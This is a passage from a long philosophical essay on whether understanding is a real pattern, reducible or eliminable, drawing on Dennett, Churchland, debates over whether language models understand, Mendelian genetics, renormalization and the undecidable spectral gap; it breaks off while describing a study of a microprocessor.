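Dennett describes three ways to predict what such a machine will do. From the physical stance, we apply the Life rule to every cell. From the design stance, we treat the machine as a computer and work out what its program will do next. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a player that knows the position and wants to win, and ask what move would be sensible. The intentional stance may take only a few seconds of thought, while the physical stance requires following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. But the intentional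 stance is also the riskiest, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and wreck the machine.

We take the intentional stance towards people all the time. If you throw a brick at someone who sees it coming, you can predict that they will duck, because they believe it will hit them and don't want it to. Nobody could make that prediction by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles. Similarly, a teacher who decides that a pupil understands addition can predict many things at once, including that the pupil will reject 1115 as the answer to 58 + 67.

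Fodor thought these predictions work because beliefs are structures in the brain, though people's mistakes make those structures harder to discern. Dennett replied that an orderly pattern can have a disorderly cause. He made a second picture with bars by scattering black dots most thickly around five positions in each row. A program then repeatedly picked three dots in a column at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although nothing in the process specified their edges. A brain could similarly produce behaviour that fits a neat set of beliefs without containing anything like a list of them.

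### Understanding as compression

The teacher's statement that the pupil understands addition is a short description of the *pupil*. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) proposes that to understand addition is to have a short description of *addition*. On this account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation.

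Wilkenfeld recalls a graduate student who memorized a long proof in logic, word for word, to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the plan of the proof and the rules of the system, and can reconstruct the rest. Similarly, a pupil who knows the hundred sums of two one-digit numbers and how to carry can add any two numbers of up to eight digits, while a table of all those sums would have ten thousand trillion entries.

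A pocket calculator also does well by this measure, since a small number of gates produces all the same sums. But Wilkenfeld means the account to apply to people, and it also requires some knowledge of which information is relevant. A calculator can't tell that a question about apples in two baskets calls for addition.

Wei points out that compression can also go too far. "Lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line" covers four possible causes of a forest fire in a few words, but someone who knows only that one of them caused a particular fire doesn't understand why that forest burned.

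### Would other observers find the same patterns?

If patterns are real, creatures unlike us should be able to find them too. The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will form roughly the same higher-level concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two observers' concepts must match.

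Suppose Alice and Bob are studying two small regions, far apart, in a tank of gas at equilibrium. Each explains what happens in the regions by a variable they don't observe directly (a "latent"). The theorem assumes that they make the same predictions about the regions and agree on dividing the gas up this way. It also assumes that each observer's latent accounts for everything the regions have in common, so once Alice knows the value of hers, learning more about one region gives her no further information about the other.

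Alice's variable is temperature, which she can also work out from either region alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a *natural latent* if it accounts for what the parts share and can be worked out from each part alone. They prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to calculate her variable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

In outline, the proof is that if each region alone determines the temperature, then the temperature is something the regions have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain the temperature. In the other direction, Bob could use the complete state of either region as his variable, since either would meet the assumptions. Alice can calculate her variable from each of these states only if each region alone determines it.

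If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the two variables can be calculated from each other and differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If it isn't, Bob may be tracking much more than temperature and may have no word for temperature itself. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited capacity to settle on natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that suffice, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

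The theorem also holds approximately when each part gives only a good estimate, as a small region of gas does. But natural latents don't always exist. A father's height and his son's are related, but neither height alone comes close to determining a variable that would explain the whole relation.

Dennett thought that observers could disagree. Two people who know Ella well might each have an account of her beliefs and desires that reliably predicts her behaviour, although the accounts sometimes conflict, even over whether she will kill herself. Each treats the other's successes as noise. Dennett held that there may be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs, and that the choice would then be up to the observer. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to observers who make the same predictions.

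McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, takes the worry about observers further, arguing that if any pattern is real, all of them are. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder, which we call noise. The sea, for example, is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. What counts as noise depends on which of these differences oceanographers are studying. McAllister argues that how many bits a pattern saves also depends on the noise that happens to accompany it, so the saving can't show that the pattern is real.

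McAllister is right that we decide how large a saving has to be before we call a pattern real, but the size of the saving isn't up to us. If the only glider on a grid is at the bottom right, we can still describe the frame as "a glider at the top left" plus a list of corrections. The list has to switch five cells off and five others on, and we need a new one at every tick. Alice and Bob would both find that this description uses more bits than it needs to.

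McAllister also argues that since the world caused all of the data, something in the world must have caused every component of it. But if the sea is 5 metres above some mark, we can write that as 1,000 metres minus 995, and we don't look for one cause that raised it by 1,000 metres and another that lowered it by 995. His objection does show that patterns can be more or less real, and that there is often no sharp answer to whether a pattern is real. This is consistent with Dennett's view, which he called "mild realism".

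### Blockhead

A harder objection comes from Blockhead, Ned Block's conversation machine that answers with stored replies. The intentional stance works as well for Blockhead as for a person. Asked whether 58 + 67 could be 1115, it will say no and give a good reason. But Block held in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. If he is right, two systems can show the same pattern in their behaviour when only one of them understands anything.

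In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) answered that Blockhead is only logically possible. Block had himself considered a rough calculation of its size. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Dennett compared the case to a cow that gives birth to an exact copy of a shark. Biologists don't need to decide whether the calf would be a shark, and he thought a theory of mind doesn't need a verdict on Blockhead either. Block's answer is that even an impossibly large counterexample refutes a claim about what intelligence *is*.

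Dennett also denied that looking up answers is a sign of stupidity. Navigators look up answers in tables that somebody worked out beforehand, and Oscar Wilde's witticisms would still have been his if he had lain awake at night preparing them. Blockhead's replies must also come from intelligent work, though perhaps not the machine's own. Block says much the same about the programmers. So someone who takes the intentional stance toward Blockhead is right to detect understanding, but can't tell from the stance whose understanding it is.

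One could add that a system understands only if it produces its replies without such an explosive growth in storage or searching. Block points out that this gives up the original idea, because it makes understanding depend partly on what happens inside the system. He seems right, and Wilkenfeld's account already includes this dependence. A pupil could pass a test on two-digit sums by memorizing a table of 10,000 answers, and the results might not reveal it. A table for eight-digit sums would be too big for any pupil to memorize, so success on those would be very good evidence that the pupil has a compact method. In practice, then, the pattern in what a system does can be good evidence of whether it understands, if we test it widely enough, but that pattern is not all there is to understanding.

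### Why both sides claim the position

Reductionists like the pattern view because it adds nothing to the lower-level facts. The Life rule explains why a glider moves, as the four ticks above show, without any extra force. Dennett granted that some enormous list of physical conditions, joined by "or", would predict everything that the intentional stance predicts.

Defenders of autonomy point out that Dennett went on to say such a list wouldn't explain what a claim about beliefs explains. His example in *Real Patterns* is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people read English, and the colour of the letters would matter much less than their meaning. For Dennett, anyone who finds a regularity like this has found a cause. The same pattern can also occur in different materials, since a chess player made of gliders and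 one made of transistors may both be trying to protect their queens.

The two sides still disagree about what would be left to explain if we could calculate everything. Dennett imagined beings who can predict every particle but have never thought of anything as having beliefs. They could predict every stop at the sign, but he thought they would find it a mystery that such physically different events all end the same way. A reductionist can reply that these beings could search their predictions for a shorter description. If they found one, it would presumably mention what people want and what they take the sign to mean.

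## The view that talk of understanding can be dropped

The shortest description that predicts what people do might not mention beliefs or understanding. Eliminative materialists think neuroscience may one day supply such a description, and that scientists would then drop our everyday notions of the mind instead of reducing them. Paul and Patricia Churchland are the best-known defenders of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces the term to a 1968 article by James Cornman.

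### From temperature to phlogiston

In *Intertheoretic Reduction*, Churchland and Churchland place episodes from the history of science along the New Wave scale of reductions. Temperature is at one end, because people kept talking about it after physicists reduced it.

Newton's mechanics is an intermediate case, because we kept its notion of length but changed it. Newton treated length as something a body simply has, but in Einstein's special relativity a body has a length only relative to a frame of reference. At everyday speeds the two theories' predictions differ too little to notice, which explains why Newton's seemed true.

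Phlogiston is at the other end. Chemists thought burning things gave off this substance, until Lavoisier showed that they take up oxygen. Scientists also gave up caloric (a fluid that was supposed to be heat), the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy and the vital spirit of early biology. Nothing in the new theories matched these things well enough to count as what people had been talking about.

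Even so, these changes were less complete than they sound. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find that much of the structure carried over from phlogiston theory to oxygen theory and from caloric theory to kinetic theory. When a chemist said that a metal had lost its phlogiston, the metal had typically combined with oxygen. The chemist had noticed a real kind of change but was wrong about what happened.

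### Everyday psychology as a failing theory

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that our everyday psychology may well be abandoned, as the theory of phlogiston was. He treats it as a theory because we explain what people do by rough laws, such as that someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will believe *q* unless they are confused or distracted. Churchland compares these laws to the gas law, except that they relate propositions instead of numbers. If everyday psychology is a theory, it can be false however obvious it seems, as was the belief that the heavens turn around us every day.

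Churchland thinks the theory has a poor record. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It is especially bad at explaining learning, because if learning consists in storing beliefs, we still need to know how infants learn to form and store beliefs in the first place. People also apply the theory to fewer things than they once did, when they explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury. Where we still use it, Churchland says, we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have grown into one connected account of human beings, and beliefs and desires have no place in it.

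Churchland concluded only that such a theory is a serious candidate for elimination, but parts of the case for this are weak. Most people who talk about beliefs aren't trying to explain sleep, and psychologists have made discoveries about belief since Sophocles. For example, Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test in which a child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. The object is then moved, and the child has to say where the person will look for it. Children learn to allow for the person's false belief between about four and six years old.

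Another objection is that the scale mixes two kinds of case. McCauley, in *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, distinguishes relations between successive theories at one level from relations between theories at different levels. The oxygen theory replaced the phlogiston theory because both were chemists' explanations of burning. Psychologists and neuroscientists mostly answer different questions, so a successful theory in one field needn't displace a theory in the other. Churchland could reply that vital spirit was a biological concept that chemists helped to eliminate. But vital spirit was supposed to be an ingredient of living things, so chemists could look for it and fail to find it. The existence of beliefs could be refuted in the same way if they are structures in the brain, as Fodor thought, but much less easily if they are patterns in behaviour, as Dennett thought.

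Defenders of autonomy often say that "belief" names an abstract role that many physical systems can fill. Churchland answers that the same defence would have saved alchemy, a terrible theory that attributed the shine of metals to a spirit called mercury. Faced with modern chemistry, an alchemist might have said that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being in whatever state makes a substance shine, melt when heated and combine with other substances in that state. The alchemist could have added that no theory of atoms would ever replace alchemy, because many different substances can be in that state.

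The story shows that multiple realization alone doesn't make a notion worth keeping. But when chemists dropped the spirit, they kept much of the grouping. They still class shiny substances that melt and form alloys together as metals, and they explain the shine by loosely held electrons.

Some philosophers think eliminativism refutes itself, because nobody can assert it without believing it. Paul Churchland replies with a parallel from Patricia Churchland. A defender of vital spirit might have argued that if vital spirit doesn't exist, anyone who denies it has none and is therefore dead, so their words mean nothing. This argument assumes that only vital spirit could make something alive, which is the point in dispute. The charge of self-refutation similarly assumes that only beliefs could make an assertion meaningful.

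Churchland's main target is states such as believing *that* it will rain, whose content a sentence can express. Understanding addition may not be such a state. If it is an ability, pupils could have it even if neuroscientists concluded that brains contain nothing like beliefs.

### Rainbows and gnomes

In *Lamia* (1819), John Keats complained that "cold philosophy" would unweave the rainbow and empty the mines of gnomes. Yudkowsky replied in a March 2008 post, summarized in *Seq Rerun Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, that scientists explained the rainbow without getting rid of it, but explained the gnomes *away*.

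The test is whether the thing is part of the correct explanation of why people believe in it. You believe you are wearing socks because light from the socks reached your eyes. A traveller who sees a mirage believes there is a lake, but the explanation of that belief involves no lake.

Suppose a teacher believes that a pupil understands addition. If we find that the pupil gets the right answers by a method that also works for new sums, we have explained the pupil's understanding. If we find that the pupil memorized the answers to this test, we have explained it away, but we have shown only that this pupil doesn't understand addition. An eliminativist needs the much stronger claim that no explanation of anyone's success will include anything that counts as understanding.

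It is hard to say what deserves the name "understanding". A real process, metals combining with oxygen, led chemists to think that metals lost phlogiston. Discovering that process didn't lead them to conclude that phlogiston was real, because phlogiston was supposed to leave the metal and oxygen enters it. To decide whether neuroscience has explained understanding or shown that it doesn't exist, we would have to say which of our beliefs about understanding must be true for it to exist.

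### Deflationists about AI

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) says that until a few years earlier, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems didn't understand the data they processed. Language models ended that agreement, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) uses "deflationists" for people who think we should describe these models in mathematical or statistical terms and avoid words like "understands". Deflationists include Noam Chomsky, Emily Bender, Murray Shanahan and Luciano Floridi.

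Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes their reason: the text these models produce "is not grounded in communicative intent". Bender and colleagues argued that the text also doesn't draw on any picture of the world or of what the reader is thinking, because training on text never gave the models practice in communicating thoughts to anybody. In a related thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps a cable between two people, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and eventually impersonates one of them, without ever having encountered the things they write about.

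Anyone who makes these arguments still relies on the notion of understanding, since they claim that people have it and language models lack it. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, comes closer to elimination by proposing that researchers replace "reasoning" with "inference", which statisticians already define without psychological terms.

Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, which here means a rule that takes a text of limited length and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). On this description, what people call reasoning is a kind of stability in these probabilities, and Højer offers two ways to measure it. Suppose a model reads "All cats are mammals. Tom is a cat. So Tom is a" and gives "mammal" a probability of 0.95 and "pet" 0.05. If we change Tom's name to Zog, it gives "mammal" 0.80 and "pet" 0.20.

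- *Sensitivity to irrelevant changes.* The new name makes no difference to the logic, but it moved 0.15 of the probability from one word to another. Højer's *ε* is an upper limit on such shifts, so for this model it must be at least 0.15.
- *Failure to draw the conclusion.* "Mammal" follows logically, so its probability should be 1. Højer's *δ* is an upper limit on the shortfall, which is 0.20 in the second case.

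A perfectly logical model would score 0 on both. Højer argues that training doesn't enforce this, because it only rewards a model for matching the statistics of its texts. Reasoning-like outputs therefore reflect regularities in the data rather than explicit logical mechanisms.

The measures are useful, but this last step doesn't follow. A pocket calculator is also a Markov kernel, since it gives the right answer with probability 1, and it works by explicit addition. So calling something a Markov kernel leaves open how it works. Højer is right that training doesn't guarantee logical consistency, but a model might still learn a logical procedure because it helps to predict the text.

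Deflationists have better evidence that cognitive words cause confusion. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that the paper that popularized "chain-of-thought" prompting hedged the word "reasoning" in its text but not in its title. Such words can also lead to false predictions. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, passed standard tests of whether it could track false beliefs, such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Someone who concluded that it understood beliefs would have expected it to cope when the bag was transparent. As Keller and Eisenmann report, Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that it often failed on changes like this. (Later researchers removed many of these errors by spelling out what a transparent bag implies, so the trouble may have been with bags more than with beliefs.)

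Grzankowski and colleagues reply that "it's just matrix multiplication" rules out understanding only if explaining a model's output by matrix multiplication competes with explaining it by understanding. We don't usually think an account of someone's neurons shows they have no thoughts. Completing "2 + 2 =" is both predicting the next token and doing arithmetic. They add that "matrix multiplication" fits any output a model could produce, so it doesn't help us predict which one it will produce.

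### A doctor and an unusual diagnosis

Queloz and Beckmann develop this last point into what they call the reintroduction argument. A doctor with a puzzling patient consults a language model, which suggests an unexpected diagnosis. To decide how far to trust it, she would normally ask whether the model understands the disease or is only repeating medical language. Suppose she takes the deflationists' advice and avoids the word "understands".

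She might begin with the mathematics. The model turns her text into numbers, passes them through many layers and produces probabilities for the next token. This description would be just as true if the diagnosis were ridiculous. Even a complete record of the calculation wouldn't be enough for her to determine whether the model had relied on superficial associations between words or on something that matches how the disease works.

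She might say instead that the model matches patterns. But only some pattern-matching deserves her trust, and the kind she wants follows the links between the disease's causes, mechanisms and symptoms. If she calls this "structure-tracking pattern-matching" and trusts only diagnoses that come from it, she is using the phrase much as she once used "understanding".

Next she looks at the model's record. It scored 95% on a benchmark of medical cases, but a model can get such a score partly by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere. She would prefer to know how it did on cases like this one. But which cases are like this one depends on what is causing the patient's symptoms, which is what she asked the model.

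So the doctor has to ask about the process that produced the answer. Would the diagnosis change if the relevant facts about the patient changed? Would it stay the same if only the wording changed? Does it fit the model's answers about treatment? Has the model learned a rule that covers many cases? Philosophers have used each of these questions to explain what understanding is. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that any vocabulary able to make the distinction she needs will bring back the notion of understanding "in all but name".

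### Does a new name change anything?

The argument shows that the doctor needs more than the generic mathematical description. It leaves open whether mathematics can express the difference, and Højer's measures express part of it. We could change the patient's name and see whether the diagnosis changes, then change the blood pressure and see whether the diagnosis changes when it should. We need to know which changes matter medically to do this, and the doctor may not know that for a rare disease.

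But asking whether the model "understands" doesn't solve this problem for her. Somebody has to know the causes of a disease to check that the model's inner workings match them. Specialists may know them. Or she may trust a general procedure because it worked on familiar diseases, but then she is again assuming that this case is similar. Benchmarks are also more reliable than the argument suggests when the patient isn't unusual. If the model was right about 95% of a random sample of a hospital's patients, it will probably be right about the next patient chosen at random.

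A deflationist might now accept the distinction but call it "tracking". The history of chemistry suggests that this could be a real change. Chemists in 1800 still needed to tell a metal from its rust, and they knew that heating certain ores with charcoal gives metal. "Oxidized" replaced "dephlogisticated" in many cases, but nobody thinks that Lavoisier had just renamed phlogiston. Churchland expected something similar for the mind. He wrote that eliminating everyday psychology wouldn't end our concern with good and bad thinking, but that we would have to restate that concern in the terms of a mature neuroscience.

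The new word might even be better. If a model tracks the structure of a disease, the doctor has a reason to rely on its diagnosis. She needn't conclude that it is conscious, means what it says or can explain its own methods, as she might if she said it understood the disease. So a deflationist can accept the distinction under a new name without losing anything the doctor needs. But the deflationist has to give up the claim that "understands" adds *only* confusion, because the word was marking a distinction that matters.

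Queloz and Beckmann could accept most of this. They say that the notion that comes back may be only a "recognisable" descendant of the old one, and they too want to remove some of its human associations. The remaining disagreement is partly about which word will mislead people less. But it is not only about words, because the links that survive, such as coping with new cases and knowing what would change the answer, are close to the centre of what most philosophers mean by understanding. Chemists, by contrast, gave up the idea that burning things lose a substance, which was central to phlogiston. So on the Churchlands' scale, understanding in language models looks more like length in relativity than like phlogiston.

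### Needed is not the same as irreducible

Even if the doctor can't do without some notion of understanding, that notion may still be reducible. A nurse needs the notion of temperature to check for a fever, yet physicists have reduced it. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, hold, much as Dennett did, that we attribute understanding to one another because it helps us predict behaviour. A reductionist can accept this explanation of why we need the notion.

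Queloz and Beckmann don't claim irreducibility either. They go on to define a model's understanding by the parts inside it that produce its answers, which resembles Kim's functional reduction. Their argument is a reason to keep the notion of understanding, but it leaves open whether understanding can be reduced.

Needing a notion also doesn't show that anything falls under it. A medieval doctor needed to know which patients would recover and used the theory of the four humours to decide, but the theory was false. The doctor with the language model needs to ask whether it understands the disease, but the answer could be no for this model, or for every model she tries.

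## What reductions in physics and biology have achieved

Past cases in science bear on whether understanding will be reduced, as temperature was, or discarded, as phlogiston was, but philosophers draw opposite lessons from the same cases. Waters (1990) describes an example in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics*. Patricia Churchland thought molecular biologists had eliminated the central causal notion of classical genetics, and she expected neuroscientists to do the same to everyday psychology. Patricia Kitcher expected psychology to keep the kind of autonomy she thought classical genetics had kept by surviving unreduced.

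### Mendel's genes and DNA

Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants in the 1860s and, without ever seeing a gene, inferred from their offspring that a plant has two copies of the factor for each trait and passes on one of them in each egg cell or pollen grain. According to his second law, plants pass on the factors for different traits independently. Suppose a plant has a "round" and a "wrinkled" copy of the gene for seed shape, and a "yellow" and a "green" copy of the gene for seed colour. Each of the four combinations should then turn up in a quarter of its egg cells.

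Biologists now know that most genes are stretches of DNA. A 1990 paper that Waters cites traced Mendel's wrinkled peas to a piece of DNA inserted into the gene for an enzyme that plants use to make starch. But Philip Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and all That*, argued that molecular biology has not reduced Mendel's genetics in the way kinetic theory reduced the gas law, because such a reduction needs three things and all three are missing.

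Deriving genetics from a lower-level theory would require a set of laws about genes to derive. Mendel's second law, that different genes are inherited independently, isn't true in general, because genes close together on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. The law could be restricted to genes on different chromosomes, but geneticists had little use for the restricted version. They found it easier to work out each case from the way chromosomes behave.

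The second is a bridge law that defines a gene in molecular terms. Length can't define a gene, because genes differ in length and, for any given length, some stretches of DNA aren't genes. We also can't define genes as the stretches that cells copy into RNA to make proteins, because some genes do other jobs. One in the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, is a place where a protein can attach and switch off the genes next to it. *Has Classical Gene Position Been Practically Reduced?* describes a similar mismatch over where a gene is. Classical geneticists located a gene at a band on a chromosome. Laboratories still use these bands, but they have no clear counterpart in the numbered positions of molecular genetics.

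Kitcher's third and best-known argument is that a molecular derivation of Mendel's law wouldn't explain it even if we had one. Before a cell divides to make eggs or sperm, its chromosomes line up in matching pairs. Each pair then separates, and one member goes to each new cell. Which member a cell gets from one pair doesn't depend on which it gets from the others, so genes on different pairs are inherited independently. This explanation doesn't mention what chromosomes are made of. If a machine separated pairs of socks and dropped one sock from each pair into a bag at random, the contents of the bag would follow the same rule. Kitcher held that a molecular account can't show what all such processes have in common, because many different forces, even gravity, could join and separate the pairs.

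Waters replied that chromosomes are a poor example of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* reports that the molecular mechanisms that pair and separate them are very uniform from yeast to humans and don't involve gravity. Dominance would have been a better example. A version of a gene is dominant if one copy is enough to produce the trait, and quite different molecular mechanisms can bring this about. Sometimes one working copy makes enough of a protein, and sometimes a faulty copy makes a protein that interferes with the normal one. But Kitcher's preference for uniform explanations would then make the classical account of dominance better than the molecular one, even though the molecular one tells us more. A doctor treating an inherited disease needs to know which mechanism causes it, because supplying the missing protein helps only if nothing interferes with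 it.

Kitcher seems right that chemistry doesn't improve the explanation of why some genes are inherited independently. But we also want to know when that explanation fails. Male house mice with one copy of a gene variant called the t-allele pass it on in 95% of their sperm instead of half, and the separation of chromosome pairs doesn't explain why.

Kitcher also accepted that molecular biology had explained things that classical geneticists took for granted. They assumed that genes, even those damaged by X-rays, can copy themselves, though chemists knew of no molecule that could. The structure of DNA showed how. In sickle-cell disease, biologists can trace how a changed gene leads to a changed protein, misshapen blood cells and blocked blood vessels. Kitcher thought this case unusually simple. More often, a mutation changes the timing of reactions in an embryo. This changes the shapes of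 cells, which affects which cells touch and therefore which other genes switch on. The explanation has to move from molecules to cells and back several times. This is a problem for the claim that everything can be derived from molecular genetics alone, but not for the weaker claim that each step has a physical explanation.

### One exponent for fluids and magnets

In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson published *More Is Different*, probably the best-known protest by a physicist against reductionism. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He argued that large systems behave in ways that take new concepts to understand. For instance, an ammonia molecule flips between two mirror-image arrangements billions of times a second. A sugar molecule also has two mirror-image forms, but it is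 too large to flip, so sugar from living things stays in one form even though the laws favour neither.

Phase transitions are a good test of Anderson's claim. If we heat water in a strong sealed container, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until they become identical at a critical temperature of about 374 °C. A magnet similarly loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. Let *t* be the fraction by which the temperature is below the critical one. When *t* is small, the difference in density is proportional to *t*^0.326, and so is the strength of magnets whose atoms can point in only two opposite directions. In both cases, dividing *t* by eight roughly halves the quantity. A chart in Physics Today (1977) shows five fluids, including xenon and two kinds of helium, on a single curve. Physicists call this agreement between different materials universality.

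They explain it by renormalization, a method that Kenneth Wilson, Leo Kadanoff and Michael Fisher did much to develop:

1. Start with a simple model of the parts. The Ising model is a grid of "spins" that each point up or down, and neighbours have less energy when they agree. Let *k* be the strength of this effect divided by the temperature. For a fluid, we can divide the container into small cells and count a cell as "up" if it is denser than average.
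2. Replace each block of neighbouring spins with a single spin, for example by majority vote, and work out how strongly neighbouring blocks affect one another. The result is a new grid with a new value of *k*.
3. Shrink the new grid until its spins are as close together as the old ones were, and repeat.

In a rough version of this for a flat grid, which Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff devised, one spin replaces four and the new value is

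*k*′ = ½ ln cosh 4*k*

If *k* starts at 0.29, the next values are 0.280, 0.264 and 0.239, and they keep falling towards zero. From far enough away, the spins look independent, so there is no magnetism. If *k* starts at 0.32, it rises to 0.331, 0.349 and 0.381 and keeps growing, which means that distant spins line up. *k* stays the same only at about 0.305, the critical point, where the grid looks the same at every scale.

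Near that point, each step multiplies the distance from 0.305 by about 1.68 and halves all lengths on the grid. In this approximation, the range over which spins influence one another therefore grows near the critical temperature with an exponent of ln 2 / ln 1.68, or about 1.34. The exact exponent for a flat grid is 1, so the approximation is crude. The calculation doesn't use the starting value of *k*.

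Real materials have many other details, such as forces between distant atoms. When physicists include these, most shrink towards zero as they repeat the steps. So xenon and a magnet start out very different but approach the same fixed point, and the behaviour near that point determines their exponents. More accurate calculations in three dimensions give 0.326. Magnets whose atoms can point in any direction approach a different fixed point and have different exponents.

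### A limit on reduction or a success?

The philosopher Robert Batterman sees a limit on reduction here. If we derived the exponent separately for xenon and for a magnet, we still wouldn't know why the two values agree. To explain that, we have to show that the differences between their parts don't affect the exponent. Batterman also points out that the explanation relies on infinite systems. At the fixed point, spins influence one another over unlimited distances, which requires infinitely many of them. In a finite sample, quantities such as magnetization change smoothly, so strictly speaking there is no phase transition.

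In *Less is Different* (2011), Jeremy Butterfield argues that emergence and reduction are compatible. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011) apply this idea to magnets and fluids in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*. By "emergence" they mean behaviour that is robust and new compared with that of the parts, and by "reduction" they mean deduction using definitions. Physicists deduce the new behaviour by letting the number of particles go to infinity, so they achieve both emergence and reduction. Butterfield and Bouatta add that a weaker form of the new behaviour already appears in finite systems, and that only this form is physically real.

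For example, if *N* spins are so tightly linked that they all point the same way, their average direction in a magnetic field of strength *h* (measured relative to the temperature) is tanh(*Nh*), where 1 means always up. If *h* is 0.001, the average is 0.001 for one spin, 0.76 for a thousand and practically 1 for a million. As the field reverses, the average changes smoothly from down to up for any finite number of spins, but with 10²⁰ spins no instrument could detect the difference from a true jump. Similarly, a crystal one centimetre across is tens of millions of atoms wide, so we can double the size of the blocks about 25 times before one block fills it, which is enough for most of the details to fade.

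Alexander Franklin agrees with Batterman that renormalization gives the best explanation of universality, but argues that this explanation is reducible because we can trace what it depends on to lower levels. According to *Phase Transitions*, some philosophers go further and treat phase transitions as paradigm examples of Nagel's kind of reduction.

Batterman is right that explaining each exponent is different from explaining why they agree. But physicists using renormalization start from the parts and work out which of their properties matter, so the agreement has a lower-level explanation too. Fodor lacked this kind of explanation when he admitted he had no idea why different mechanisms would obey the same law. Renormalization also supports a kind of autonomy, since a physicist can study critical behaviour without knowing which fluid is in the container. Butterfield and Bouatta concede,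 though, that most systems have no well-defined infinite limit, so the method doesn't apply to them in this form.

### When no general derivation exists

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that there is no general method for deriving some higher-level facts. The spectral gap is the difference between a quantum system's lowest possible energy and the next lowest. A material is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed size however large the sample grows. It is gapless if, in an infinitely large sample, the possible energies form a continuous range starting at the lowest. Much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures depends on whether it is gapped or gapless.

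The proof concerns square grids of identical particles that interact only with their neighbours, always by the same rule. A few finite tables of numbers specify such a grid completely. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Cubitt and colleagues used this result as follows:

- For each input, they designed a grid whose lowest-energy state encodes the entire history of a computation on that input.
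- They gave the halting state extra energy.
- The extra energy from a single computation would be negligible in a huge grid, so they used a pattern of tiles that repeats the computation in squares of many sizes. If the program halts, the costs add up.

The grid is gapped if the program halts and gapless if it runs forever. A procedure that could classify every grid would therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such procedure exists. Cubitt and colleagues also proved that for some individual grids, neither answer can be proved from the axioms of mathematics.

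This case needs no bridge law, because "gapless" is already defined in terms of the grid's energies. So even when we can define a higher-level property in lower-level terms, we may be unable to derive whether a system has it, which means that a complete theory of the parts doesn't guarantee a derivation of everything else.

But the theorem doesn't help defenders of autonomy much. The rules for the particles still fix whether there is a gap, so supervenience still holds. And no higher-level theory can give us a procedure for classifying every grid correctly, because that procedure would also solve Turing's problem. Physicists can still settle particular cases, and have proved that several well-known models are gapped or gapless. They can also, in principle, calculate the gap of any finite grid. But they can't always extrapolate to larger grids, because a grid may look gapless until it reaches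 a certain size and then suddenly show a gap, and no general method can predict that size.

The grids are also highly artificial. Later work extended the result to one-dimensional chains, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, showed that this version is fragile. It relies on an exact cancellation of energies at the markers that divide the chain into segments. Adding an arbitrarily small energy to each marker breaks the cancellation, and then one can settle the question by checking chains up to a certain length. They think such a simple change is unlikely to work for the two-dimensional grids, but this is still open.

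### A microprocessor with every part known

Conversely, scientists can calculate everything a system does and still fail to explain how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip from an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors so accurately that a simulator could reproduce the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each as a behaviour of an animal.

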